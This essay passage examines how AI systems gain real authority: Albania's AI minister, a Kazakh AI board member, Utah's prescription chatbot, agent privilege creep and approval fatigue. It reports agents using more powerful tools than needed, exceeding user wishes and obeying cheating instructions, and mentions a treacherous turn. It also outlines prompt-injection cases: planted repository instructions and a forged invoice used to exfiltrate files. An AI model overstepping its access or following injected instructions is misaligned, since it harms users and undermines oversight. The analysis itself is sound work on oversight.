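People can also follow a robot because they think it has useful information. At Georgia Tech in 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues filled a corridor with smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed a robot that offered to guide them out, although half had just watched it navigate badly. They treated its directions as information, as a driver treats a satnav's, and nobody had given it the right to command them.

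Experiments with unethical workplace instructions have found a clearer difference between human and AI supervisors. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (2024), ran four experiments with 1,701 participants. Participants were consistently less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The first experiment suggested that this is because people attribute less of a mind to an AI, meaning less ability to think, intend and feel. The next two tested this explanation by varying how much mind an AI or human supervisor appeared to have. The fourth put money at stake and found the same resistance. The difference depended on participants' age and on how readily they generally complied without dissent.

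This is good evidence that a known AI has a narrower zone of acceptance for unethical orders. It is weaker evidence about routine orders, because unethical ones already lie near or beyond the edge of the zone. The participants also risked little by refusing, whereas a delivery driver who ignores an app's instructions may lose work, and she knows that the company backs the app. The company's power to pay or dismiss her is the main reason she complies, whether or not she thinks the software has a mind.

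People also seem less resistant when the AI recommends what they already want to do. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Margarita Leib and colleagues paid participants according to the die roll they reported, which only they could see, so they could earn more by lying. Advice that encouraged lying made people lie more, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. The encouragement to lie worked equally well whether an AI or a person had written it, even when participants were told that the source was an AI. The source did matter in the study by Lanz and her co-authors, perhaps because participants there were ordered to do wrong for someone else rather than given an excuse to do wrong for themselves.

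AI agents may obey more readily than people do. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that language models carried out explicit instructions to cheat far more often than human agents given the same instructions. A company that replaces the staff between its director and its warehouse with AI agents therefore loses some people who might have refused. The debate over AI-enabled coups includes the same concern about replacing soldiers and officials.

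### Whose name is on the message

In the studies of AI supervisors, people mostly know that the supervisor is an AI. At the furniture maker, the same instruction could reach the warehouse in two other ways, and either would largely remove the resistance that Lanz and her co-authors found.

One way for an AI agent to get people to follow its instructions is to write in a manager's name. Workers then judge the order as they would judge one from the manager. The fraud at Arup worked in the same way. Readers are poor at telling AI-written text from human writing. In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed about 4,600 people online profiles written by people or by language models weaker than today's, and the participants identified the source correctly only slightly more than half the time. Workers therefore need some other way to check who sent an order, such as a signed message or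 a call back to the manager's known number.

An AI can also draft a message that the manager reads and sends. The manager's name on it is then genuine, and she is responsible for the order. But the AI may have chosen which supplier to mention first, how urgent the task sounds and what to leave out. Another experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests that AI help with drafting can also shift the writer's own opinions. About 1,500 people wrote short texts on whether social media is good for society, with help from an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Their texts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

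In a 2025 survey of 1,100 professionals, Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman found that 83% considered a supervisor sincere when AI had helped only a little with a message, but at most 52% did when it had helped a lot. The messages were congratulations, where sincerity matters more than in a routine note, and the survey measured opinions of the supervisor, not obedience. Still, the result gives managers a reason not to disclose AI drafting. Recipients are therefore least likely to know about an AI's role when its words carry the most authority, under a manager's name.

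### Albania's AI minister

An organisation can also give an AI system a formal office, and Albania has given one the most senior title so far. Its government launched a chatbot called Diella in January 2025, and Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister that September. According to The Standard's *Diella* (2025), Diella was to take charge of public tenders, and Rama promised this would end corruption in government contracts. A minister who really decided which companies win state contracts would control a great deal of money.

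The legal basis for Diella's appointment consisted only of wording in two presidential decrees, one appointing Rama and the other his cabinet. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out that wording, arguing that the decrees created a new ministerial structure without any basis in the constitution. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026, and also held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers.

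The court decided that it had no jurisdiction, partly because it could find no actual office-holder whose appointment it might review. It did not rule that a program may be a minister. Veritas' *Diella qëndron në qeveri. Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD* (2026) reproduces the court's announcement, which also says that the wording affects only the prime minister, for whom the first decree creates a responsibility. The full reasoning came out on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's description of Diella as a program with no legal capacity or rights of its own, which officials use to process procurement data. The title survived largely because the majority found that it conferred no power. Two judges dissented and would have struck the wording down.

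Diella's practical role is also mostly in the future. In *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a speech published by the government's Media and Information Agency, Rama said that the state was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella would gather each bidder's documents from more than 40 public registers and oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, while people would continue to make the decisions. In the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, likewise described AI in procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year.

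If the government builds this system, Diella could influence contracts without any formal power. If only one manufacturer can meet a specification for road-building equipment, the responsible official has a single bid to approve, and whoever wrote the specification has made most of the decision.

The National Agency for the Information Society developed Diella, Albania's AI minister. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The agency's director and deputy director face charges but had not been indicted by August, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. Rama presented an AI minister as incorruptible. A bidder can't bribe a program, but could bribe the officials who write its instructions and corrupt the system through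 them.

### A board seat in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's largest state-owned holding company, a $96 billion fund. In October 2025 it announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board of directors as a voting member. The vote's legal force is doubtful, since the country's general law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for natural persons.

Even if an AI director's vote is valid, it decides the outcome only when the other directors split evenly. Suppose a board has nine members, one of them an AI, and each of the other eight votes yes or no by coin toss. They split four to four in 70 of the 256 possible combinations, so the AI would decide about 27% of votes. Real directors discuss matters beforehand and usually agree, so the true figure is much lower. SKAI probably has more influence through the analysis it gives the other directors before they vote.

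The state, as the fund's owner, can replace the whole board. Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, reports that the government is again moving to overhaul the fund after a corruption scandal. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that Kassymbek became the fund's head on 1 December and that President Tokayev called for major reform. SKAI's place in the reorganised fund is unclear.

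### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's chatbot in Utah has no title, but it comes much closer than Diella to making decisions that other people act on. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced what it called the first state-approved program in the US to let an AI system legally take part in decisions on renewing prescriptions. When a patient asks for a renewal online, the chatbot checks the medication, side effects, allergies and possible interactions, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can renew only existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

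A waiver allows Doctronic's AI system to refill prescriptions in Utah. State and federal rules normally restrict prescribing to licensed professionals, but a 2024 law lets a Utah office suspend state requirements for AI trials. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the waiver's length at 12 months and allows either the office or the company to end it at any time and for any reason. The agreement does not prevent patients from suing the company if the system harms them.

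The chatbot's authority is meant to grow in three phases:

| Phase | What the physician does | What the pharmacist acts on |
|---|---|---|
| One | Approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | A physician's decision |
| Two | Reviews every renewal soon afterwards | The system's decision, which a physician may correct later |
| Three | Reviews a random sample | The system's decision, in most cases final |

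In April, physicians were still approving every renewal in Utah's AI prescription pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The chatbot recommended renewals, but the power to renew came from the physician's licence. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, describes Utah as letting a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, which fits the program's later phases better.

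That letter answered a demand from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board to suspend the program at once. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that nobody had consulted it. It also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, since patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state replied that its own medical reviewers had examined the plan and that physicians were checking each case. It refused to suspend the program, and the board couldn't force it to because the board's role is only advisory. A physician can overrule the chatbot, a pharmacist or patient can ask for a physician, and the state office can shut the program down.

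After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. When physicians and the system disagreed, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk from none to minor-to-moderate, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system, though the office thought safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

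How much a clean record proves depends on the number of cases. Phase one covers the first 250 patients and phase two the next 1,000, according to Healthesystems, while Medical Economics (2026) gives the first threshold as 250 decisions in each class of drug. Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find none that is dangerous. The true rate of dangerous renewals could still be 1.2%, because a system with that rate would produce a clean run of 250 about one time in twenty:

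(1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

After 1,250 clean cases, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 0.24% on the rate of dangerous renewals, or 240 in every 100,000. In phase three, a physician would see only those that fell into the sample. Counting 250 cases separately for each drug class would be a stronger test, because a system that is safe with blood-pressure pills may be less safe with drugs that need regular blood tests.

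Utah has extended the approach to other companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI as well as Doctronic, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

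## How permissions build up through routine delegation

Utah officials wrote down in advance the stages by which Doctronic's chatbot would gain authority. Most AI agents gain permissions without such a plan, as people grant them one at a time to fix small problems. Security specialists use the term "privilege creep" for the gradual build-up of permissions that people grant for a purpose and never remove.

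Suppose the furniture maker's invoice agent stops in March because it can't find a delivery note. The goods went to a rented warehouse whose records are in a folder the agent can't open. The technician could grant access to that folder alone, but she would have to find out which folder it is, what else it holds and whether the agent will need another one next week. Instead she lets the agent read every file on the company's shared drive, which takes a minute, and the supplier gets paid that afternoon. In June the company stops renting the warehouse, but the agent can still read every file.

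People have little incentive to correct this. If the technician narrows the access and makes a mistake, payments stop and her colleagues complain, whereas probably nothing happens if she leaves it alone. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, quoted by Zorz (2026) in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, says that companies put off restricting a new agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Microsoft's *CloudKnox Permissions Management CIEM White Paper* likewise attributes the gap between granted and used permissions to missing procedures, not bad intent.

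### Grants and removals

An agent's permissions are a stock that grants increase and removals reduce:

permissions after t months = starting permissions + (grants per month − removals per month) × t

Suppose the invoice agent starts with 10 permissions, and each month technicians grant five more and remove one. After two years it holds 10 + (5 − 1) × 24 = 106 permissions. If its job still requires only 10, the other 96 are surplus. The table compares this with two other ways of removing permissions.

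| Removals | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 10 | 58 | 106 |
| One a month, plus a clean-up back to 10 after one year | 10 | 10 | 58 |
| 10% of the stock each month | 10 | 39 | 47 |

Removing 10% of permissions a month is no stricter at first, since 10% of 10 is one. But removals rise as permissions accumulate, and the total levels off at 50, when five removals a month offset five grants. The single clean-up only delays the growth by a year.

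The surplus can also grow without any new grants. If the company stops using the agent, all 106 of its permissions immediately become surplus. Real grants also vary more in size than those in this example, because one click on "all files" can add thousands of permissions.

### Inherited, shared and borrowed access

Employees accumulate permissions, especially when they change jobs. AI agents accumulate them faster and in ways that are harder to see, partly because an agent often starts with all of its user's permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. If the user connects it with an older type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. To summarise the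 open issues in one repository, it needs just two read-only tools.

A person with access to many repositories would probably never open most of them, but an agent may do so because it is following instructions written by a stranger. In 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs described an attack in which instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix code, which requires write permission, and the one after that might require access to another repository.

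An agent that several teams share can also hold more permissions than each team's work requires. Suppose the purchasing, sales and warehouse teams use one stock-keeping agent, and each team's work requires 10 permissions that the others' work doesn't. The agent holds 30 permissions, 20 more than it needs for any one team. If the sales team stops using it, the technician can't tell from the list which 10 to remove, and no manager is responsible for finding out.

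Companies have a routine for ending an employee's access, because the personnel department knows her last day. Software accounts have no such date and often fall out of use, according to Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024). Tal Baron, the head of Arrakis Security, describes the same problem with abandoned agents in Pogorelec's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026), saying that nobody removes anything "because in most companies nobody owns it".

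An agent can also benefit from permissions it never receives. Suppose the furniture maker's scheduling agent asks a personnel agent who can work on Saturday. The personnel agent checks the staff files and replies that one man can't, because he has a hospital appointment. The scheduling agent now has medical information, although it isn't permitted to read the staff files. Pogorelec describes agents that pass tasks to others in this way and receive output produced with the other agent's permissions, without receiving the permissions themselves. A reviewer who checks each agent's permissions separately would find nothing wrong.

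In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a folder containing a company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy". AI agents can have the same problem. The compiler could misuse its permission only through a file name, whereas an agent accepts requests in ordinary language and may combine information from many sources in its answer.

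### What surveys and scans have measured

In Illumio's 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, 70% said their organisations now let AI make some decisions and take some actions that needed a person's approval a year earlier. This figure doesn't measure how much authority they delegated, since a company that lets an agent reset passwords counts the same as one that lets it change live software. Zorz also reports that 84% claimed they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

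*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 26% of respondents were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions unsupervised. In the stock-and-flow model, an agent with that power would control both the granting and the removal of permissions, perhaps including its own.

In Illumio's survey, 26% of respondents also said an AI agent or tool had connected to their organisation's systems without security approval, 24% said AI had accessed data it shouldn't have, and 24% said it had produced or triggered an unauthorised action. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey by the research firm EMA. The two surveys may still be consistent, because up to 74% of the organisations in Illumio's survey could have had at least one of these problems, if none had more than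 one.

Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to one another, so it benefits if companies worry about what their agents can reach. But the respondents' answers only partly matched its sales message. Although 69% agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, only 25% named an explicit definition of permitted actions as one of their two main controls.

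Arrakis, which sells security for AI agents, examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks, though those customers may not be typical. Of the agents that were switched on, 76% had not run in 60 days. Some of these were not abandoned, because some agents run only once a quarter and would count as idle for about 31 of every 91 days. The 44% that had not run in 180 days are therefore a better guide to how many agents companies have forgotten.

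A dormant agent keeps its credentials. Arrakis found that 19% of the agents it examined used keys or tokens that never expire, written directly into their settings. People outside the company could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through a web address that didn't check who was calling. Anyone who found the address could run the agent with all its old access.

### The 1% and 99.8% figures

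Parkinson and colleagues argue that organisations rarely achieve least privilege, citing a finding that accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. The figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments and ends by inviting readers to try Microsoft's product for managing permissions.

Microsoft's counting method makes a tiny percentage of permissions used almost inevitable. The main cloud services offer more than 40,000 permissions between them, and over half of the accounts were "super admins", which hold every permission on every resource. Even an administrator whose work was varied enough to use 400 different permissions would have used only 1%. More than 60% of accounts had used none in the previous 90 days. The figure is good evidence that organisations hand out full administrator access freely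 and leave idle accounts open, but much weaker evidence about accounts that were given only a short list of permissions.

Other editions give similar results. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90% of accounts used less than 5% of their permissions, and the 2024 report puts use at 2% across 209 million accounts in 2023. The samples differ, so the change from 1% to 2% doesn't show an improvement. More hopefully, the share of inactive software accounts fell from 80% to 40% in a year. Microsoft credits its own product and growing awareness among its customers, but the share would also fall if customers added many new, active accounts without deleting old ones.

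*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022), a paper mostly by university researchers, examined 447,238 workflows. These are scripts that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test code whenever somebody changes it. The researchers found that 99.8% were "overprivileged", meaning they could change the code in their repository as well as read it.

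GitHub gave every workflow write access by default, and the researchers counted the workflows whose developers had set permissions themselves. They found only 900, or 0.2%, and 62% of those limited access to reading. The researchers did not test what access each workflow needed, so the result mainly shows that almost everybody keeps the default. GitHub had introduced the finer settings only in 2021, the year the search for repositories ended. The sample also leaned towards projects where some workflows had a reason to write, because the researchers found repositories by looking for changes and other events that workflows had caused.

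Changing a default slows the growth of surplus permissions but doesn't remove existing ones. In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default, but only for new organisations and repositories (GitHub, 2023). Four months later, it found that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they didn't need.

### Whether unused permissions amount to power

The number of permissions an agent holds is a poor measure of its power. An agent with 10,000 permissions to read old product photographs can do less than one with a single permission to make payments. A permission also has no effect until a person or program finds and uses it.

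The Hugging Face intrusion showed that agents can search quickly. Suppose an account holds 1,000 unused permissions, five of which would let an intruder do serious harm. An intruder testing them in random order would find the first harmful one after about 167 attempts on average, because the five divide the list into six stretches of equal length on average. That would take a person testing 20 an hour more than eight hours, and an agent testing one a second less than three minutes.

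Reports from security companies suggest that attackers now use AI mainly for speed. Sophos (2026) found that AI was shortening attacks, but saw only limited evidence of entirely new types. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which draws on data from thousands of organisations, reaches much the same conclusion about cloud services. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracks intruders who used autonomous agents to automate attacks with standard tools. All three companies sell defences, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the threat, but they could have made more alarming claims than that AI speeds up familiar attacks.

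Agents also use permissions they don't need even when no one is attacking them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 AI agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. An agent that picks whichever tool looks likely to work has no reason to prefer the weaker one.

Some permissions become dangerous only in combination. Parkinson and colleagues single out the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. The invoice agent could read and answer suppliers' emails from the beginning, so it already had the last two. It gained access to private data when the technician opened the shared drive. A forged invoice could now contain instructions to email the company's files to a thief. A reviewer checking every set of three permissions would have 120 sets to check for the agent's original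 10 permissions, and 192,920 for the 106 it holds after two years.

Surplus permissions do give defenders one advantage. If an agent has never used a permission, the first use should stand out. But this helps only if somebody is watching, and about half of Illumio's respondents could not say that they see everything their agents do.

### The case for broad access

Companies have good reasons to give agents more access than a task requires. An agent that keeps stopping to ask for permission saves little work, and nobody can list in advance everything a varied job will involve. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes how security chiefs are therefore trying to restrict agents while keeping them useful. Some companies openly accept the tradeoff, and Lagonsin reports that 56% of Illumio's respondents were willing to accept more cyber risk than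 a year earlier.

Granting broad access can be a sensible choice. Suppose that with narrow access the invoice agent stops twice a week, and each stop costs €30 of somebody's time, or €3,120 a year in total. Broad access avoids the stops but adds a 1% chance each year of losing €200,000, an average of €2,000 a year. The furniture maker is better off with broad access, as long as its estimate of the risk is about right. The figures from Illumio and Arrakis don't show whether companies in general lose more than they gain from broad access, because they cover the problems but not the work that broad access made possible.

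Productivity is a reason to grant access in March, but a much weaker reason to keep it after June, once the task is over. When the rented warehouse closes, the €3,120 saving disappears but the €2,000 risk remains.

But removing a permission also takes staff time, because someone has to check whether anything still depends on it. Microsoft warns that cleaning up software accounts can break programs that have their credentials written into the code. If the work costs €500, it is worth doing to end a €2,000 risk, but not to remove a permission that adds €5 of risk a year. A company that decides each case separately may therefore have good reason to keep thousands of minor permissions. Yet Dunagan and colleagues found that permissions that look harmless individually can together give access to many systems.

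## Approval fatigue and rubber-stamping

A company can have a person approve each of an agent's actions instead of giving the agent a standing permission. Suppose the furniture maker's finance director requires her own approval for every payment over €1,000. She keeps the formal right to decide, but if she clicks "approve" without opening the invoice, the agent in effect chooses which payments the company makes. This rubber-stamping often follows from approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many requests.

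### Formal and real authority

Economists described how this happens between managers and their staff long before companies used AI agents. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which the furniture maker's scheduling agent has over the warehouse. In their model, a principal chooses one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and at least one is so bad that choosing at random would be worse than choosing none.

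The principal studies the projects and learns with probability E how each would turn out. Otherwise she learns nothing. The agent does the same and succeeds with probability e. If the principal knows the outcomes, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent knows them, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability

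(1 − E)e

Suppose the agent learns the outcomes 90% of the time (e = 0.9), while the principal has less and less time to study them:

| Principal's chance of knowing (E) | Principal's choice prevails | Agent's choice prevails | Neither knows, so nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The principal could overrule the agent in every row, yet his share of the decisions rises from 18% to 81%.

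Aghion and Tirole assume that a principal who knows nothing prefers the agent's proposal to doing nothing, because his favourite project never loses her money, even if it isn't the one she would choose. In a footnote, they add that her formal authority would keep some force if one of the relevant projects could lose her money. If she could verify the agent's evidence, she could refuse to approve anything until he had ruled that project out.

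Approving an AI agent's requests unread can make sense if harmful ones are rare enough. If the director saves €30 of her time by approving a request unread, and a harmful request costs €200,000, she comes out ahead only if fewer than about one request in 6,700 is harmful. She can estimate that rate from experience if the agent makes ordinary mistakes, but experience is a much poorer guide if the agent behaves well to gain trust, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

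The model also explains why a good agent gets less supervision. The principal's gain from raising E is proportional to 1 − αe, where α is the share of her best possible profit that she can expect from the agent's favourite project. When e is 0.9, this quantity is 0.55 if α is 0.5, but only 0.145 if α is 0.95. Checking the more trustworthy agent is worth about a quarter as much, so a sensible principal checks less. She also checks less when she has many subordinates or a decision is urgent.

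Aghion and Tirole see one advantage in rubber-stamping, because a subordinate puts more work into finding good projects if he doesn't expect his boss to overrule him. An AI agent probably doesn't work less hard when it expects to be overruled. A company that gives up control by no longer checking its agent may therefore only save time.

### Browser warnings and medication alerts

In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published an analysis of more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a website's certificate, and Firefox users clicked through 33%. Users of both browsers clicked through fewer than a quarter of warnings about malicious software and phishing. Certificate warnings often result from a harmless mistake by the site's owner, which may have taught people to disregard them.

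Repetition also dulls attention quickly. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second viewing. It dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

Doctors override many of the alerts they see when prescribing drugs. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49% and 96%. But an override can be the right decision, for example if the alert warns about a combination of drugs that the patient has taken safely for years. In a 2014 paper, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined about 157,000 alerts, of which doctors had overridden 53%, and judged roughly half of the overrides they sampled to be appropriate.

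### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

These rates don't show that users are careless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. The same users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they exercise judgement over the general direction of the work. This comparison is also ambiguous, since a user may reject a harmless plan because she prefers another.

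To measure attention, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. A classifier, an AI model that checks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed.

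The experiment is good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers, but the 13.6% may be too low for real work because the testers had none of their own code at stake. The fall to 5% may be partly because people who click quickly get through more requests, so they made up more of those still being tested by then. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default.

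Many users stop approving individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites Anthropic data showing that new users let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic treats this as a sign of growing trust, but notes that some users may just be changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

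Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That could be better supervision than clicking through approval requests, but the figures don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments. An interruption comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

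In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar permission requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Some also found that agents did more than they had been asked to do while staying within the permitted workspace, so a permission request might never have appeared.

Reading a request more closely doesn't help if it contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Even a careful reader of that request has a low E in Aghion and Tirole's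 model.

### Reviewing twice as much code

In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got into the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and based its main estimates on the 564 who were active for at least three months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The share that developers later undid did not rise.

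Human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. These figures imply that people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests, while the number without a human reviewer's comment quadrupled. Over the same period, AI review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

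The steady revert rate doesn't show that human review remained effective. Human comments may have prevented few reverts to begin with, or AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. The rate may also miss much of the harm, because developers may repair a faulty change instead of reverting it, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

Other figures from the company are inconclusive. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old or new faults. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was not significantly more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, so the company had more to deal with even though their share stayed flat. He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but they can't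 rule out defects, incidents or code that is harder to maintain.

Reviewers of open-source code also became more lenient toward AI. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests. They approved 30.1% of the requests in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Their comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more generous. They still withheld approval in most reviews, which falls well short of rubber-stamping. The study also did not measure code quality directly, so approvals may have risen because the AI's code improved.

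It is less clear that people review AI-written code less often than human-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from AI developers and found a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between the review rates for AI-written and other changes. The gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

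### Making approval mean something

Hospitals have tried interrupting doctors less often and more forcefully. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two medical centres that used the same information about drug interactions. One ranked its alerts by severity and blocked the most dangerous combinations. Doctors there accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts, compared with 10% at the centre that presented all alerts the same way. The two centres may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that people take an alert more seriously when they see fewer trivial ones.

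A company that wants people to review only an AI agent's serious requests has to decide which requests those are. A finance director with an hour to review 60 payments can spend a minute on each. She can spend ten minutes on each if the system sends her only the six riskiest, but then she won't see any fraud among the other 54.

In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program returns to requesting the user's approval. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The classifier is probably an improvement on an inattentive user, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes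 changes themselves. Automatic mode also gives another AI system authority over most of the agent's actions.

Approval by category lets a person settle many requests with one rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that judged every action.

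People mostly used the rules to put off deciding, choosing "ask" for 81% of them. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, while people in the group without rules approved only 40% of the same actions. Selection explains some of this difference, because people who had chosen "never" no longer received those requests, but it doesn't explain why the group with rules blocked less overall. Yan's study was too short to test fatigue, and people had nothing of their own to lose. The 16 "never" rules did block 31 excessive actions without needing anyone's attention. A company may get more from a few firm prohibitions than from asking every user to set preferences.

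Planted test cases are already common in airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. They are used partly because people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. The researchers later reduced such misses by adding short periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback. But in a 2025 study by Grant Ho and colleagues of more than 19,000 employees at a Californian health system, training made very little difference to how often employees fell for simulated phishing emails.

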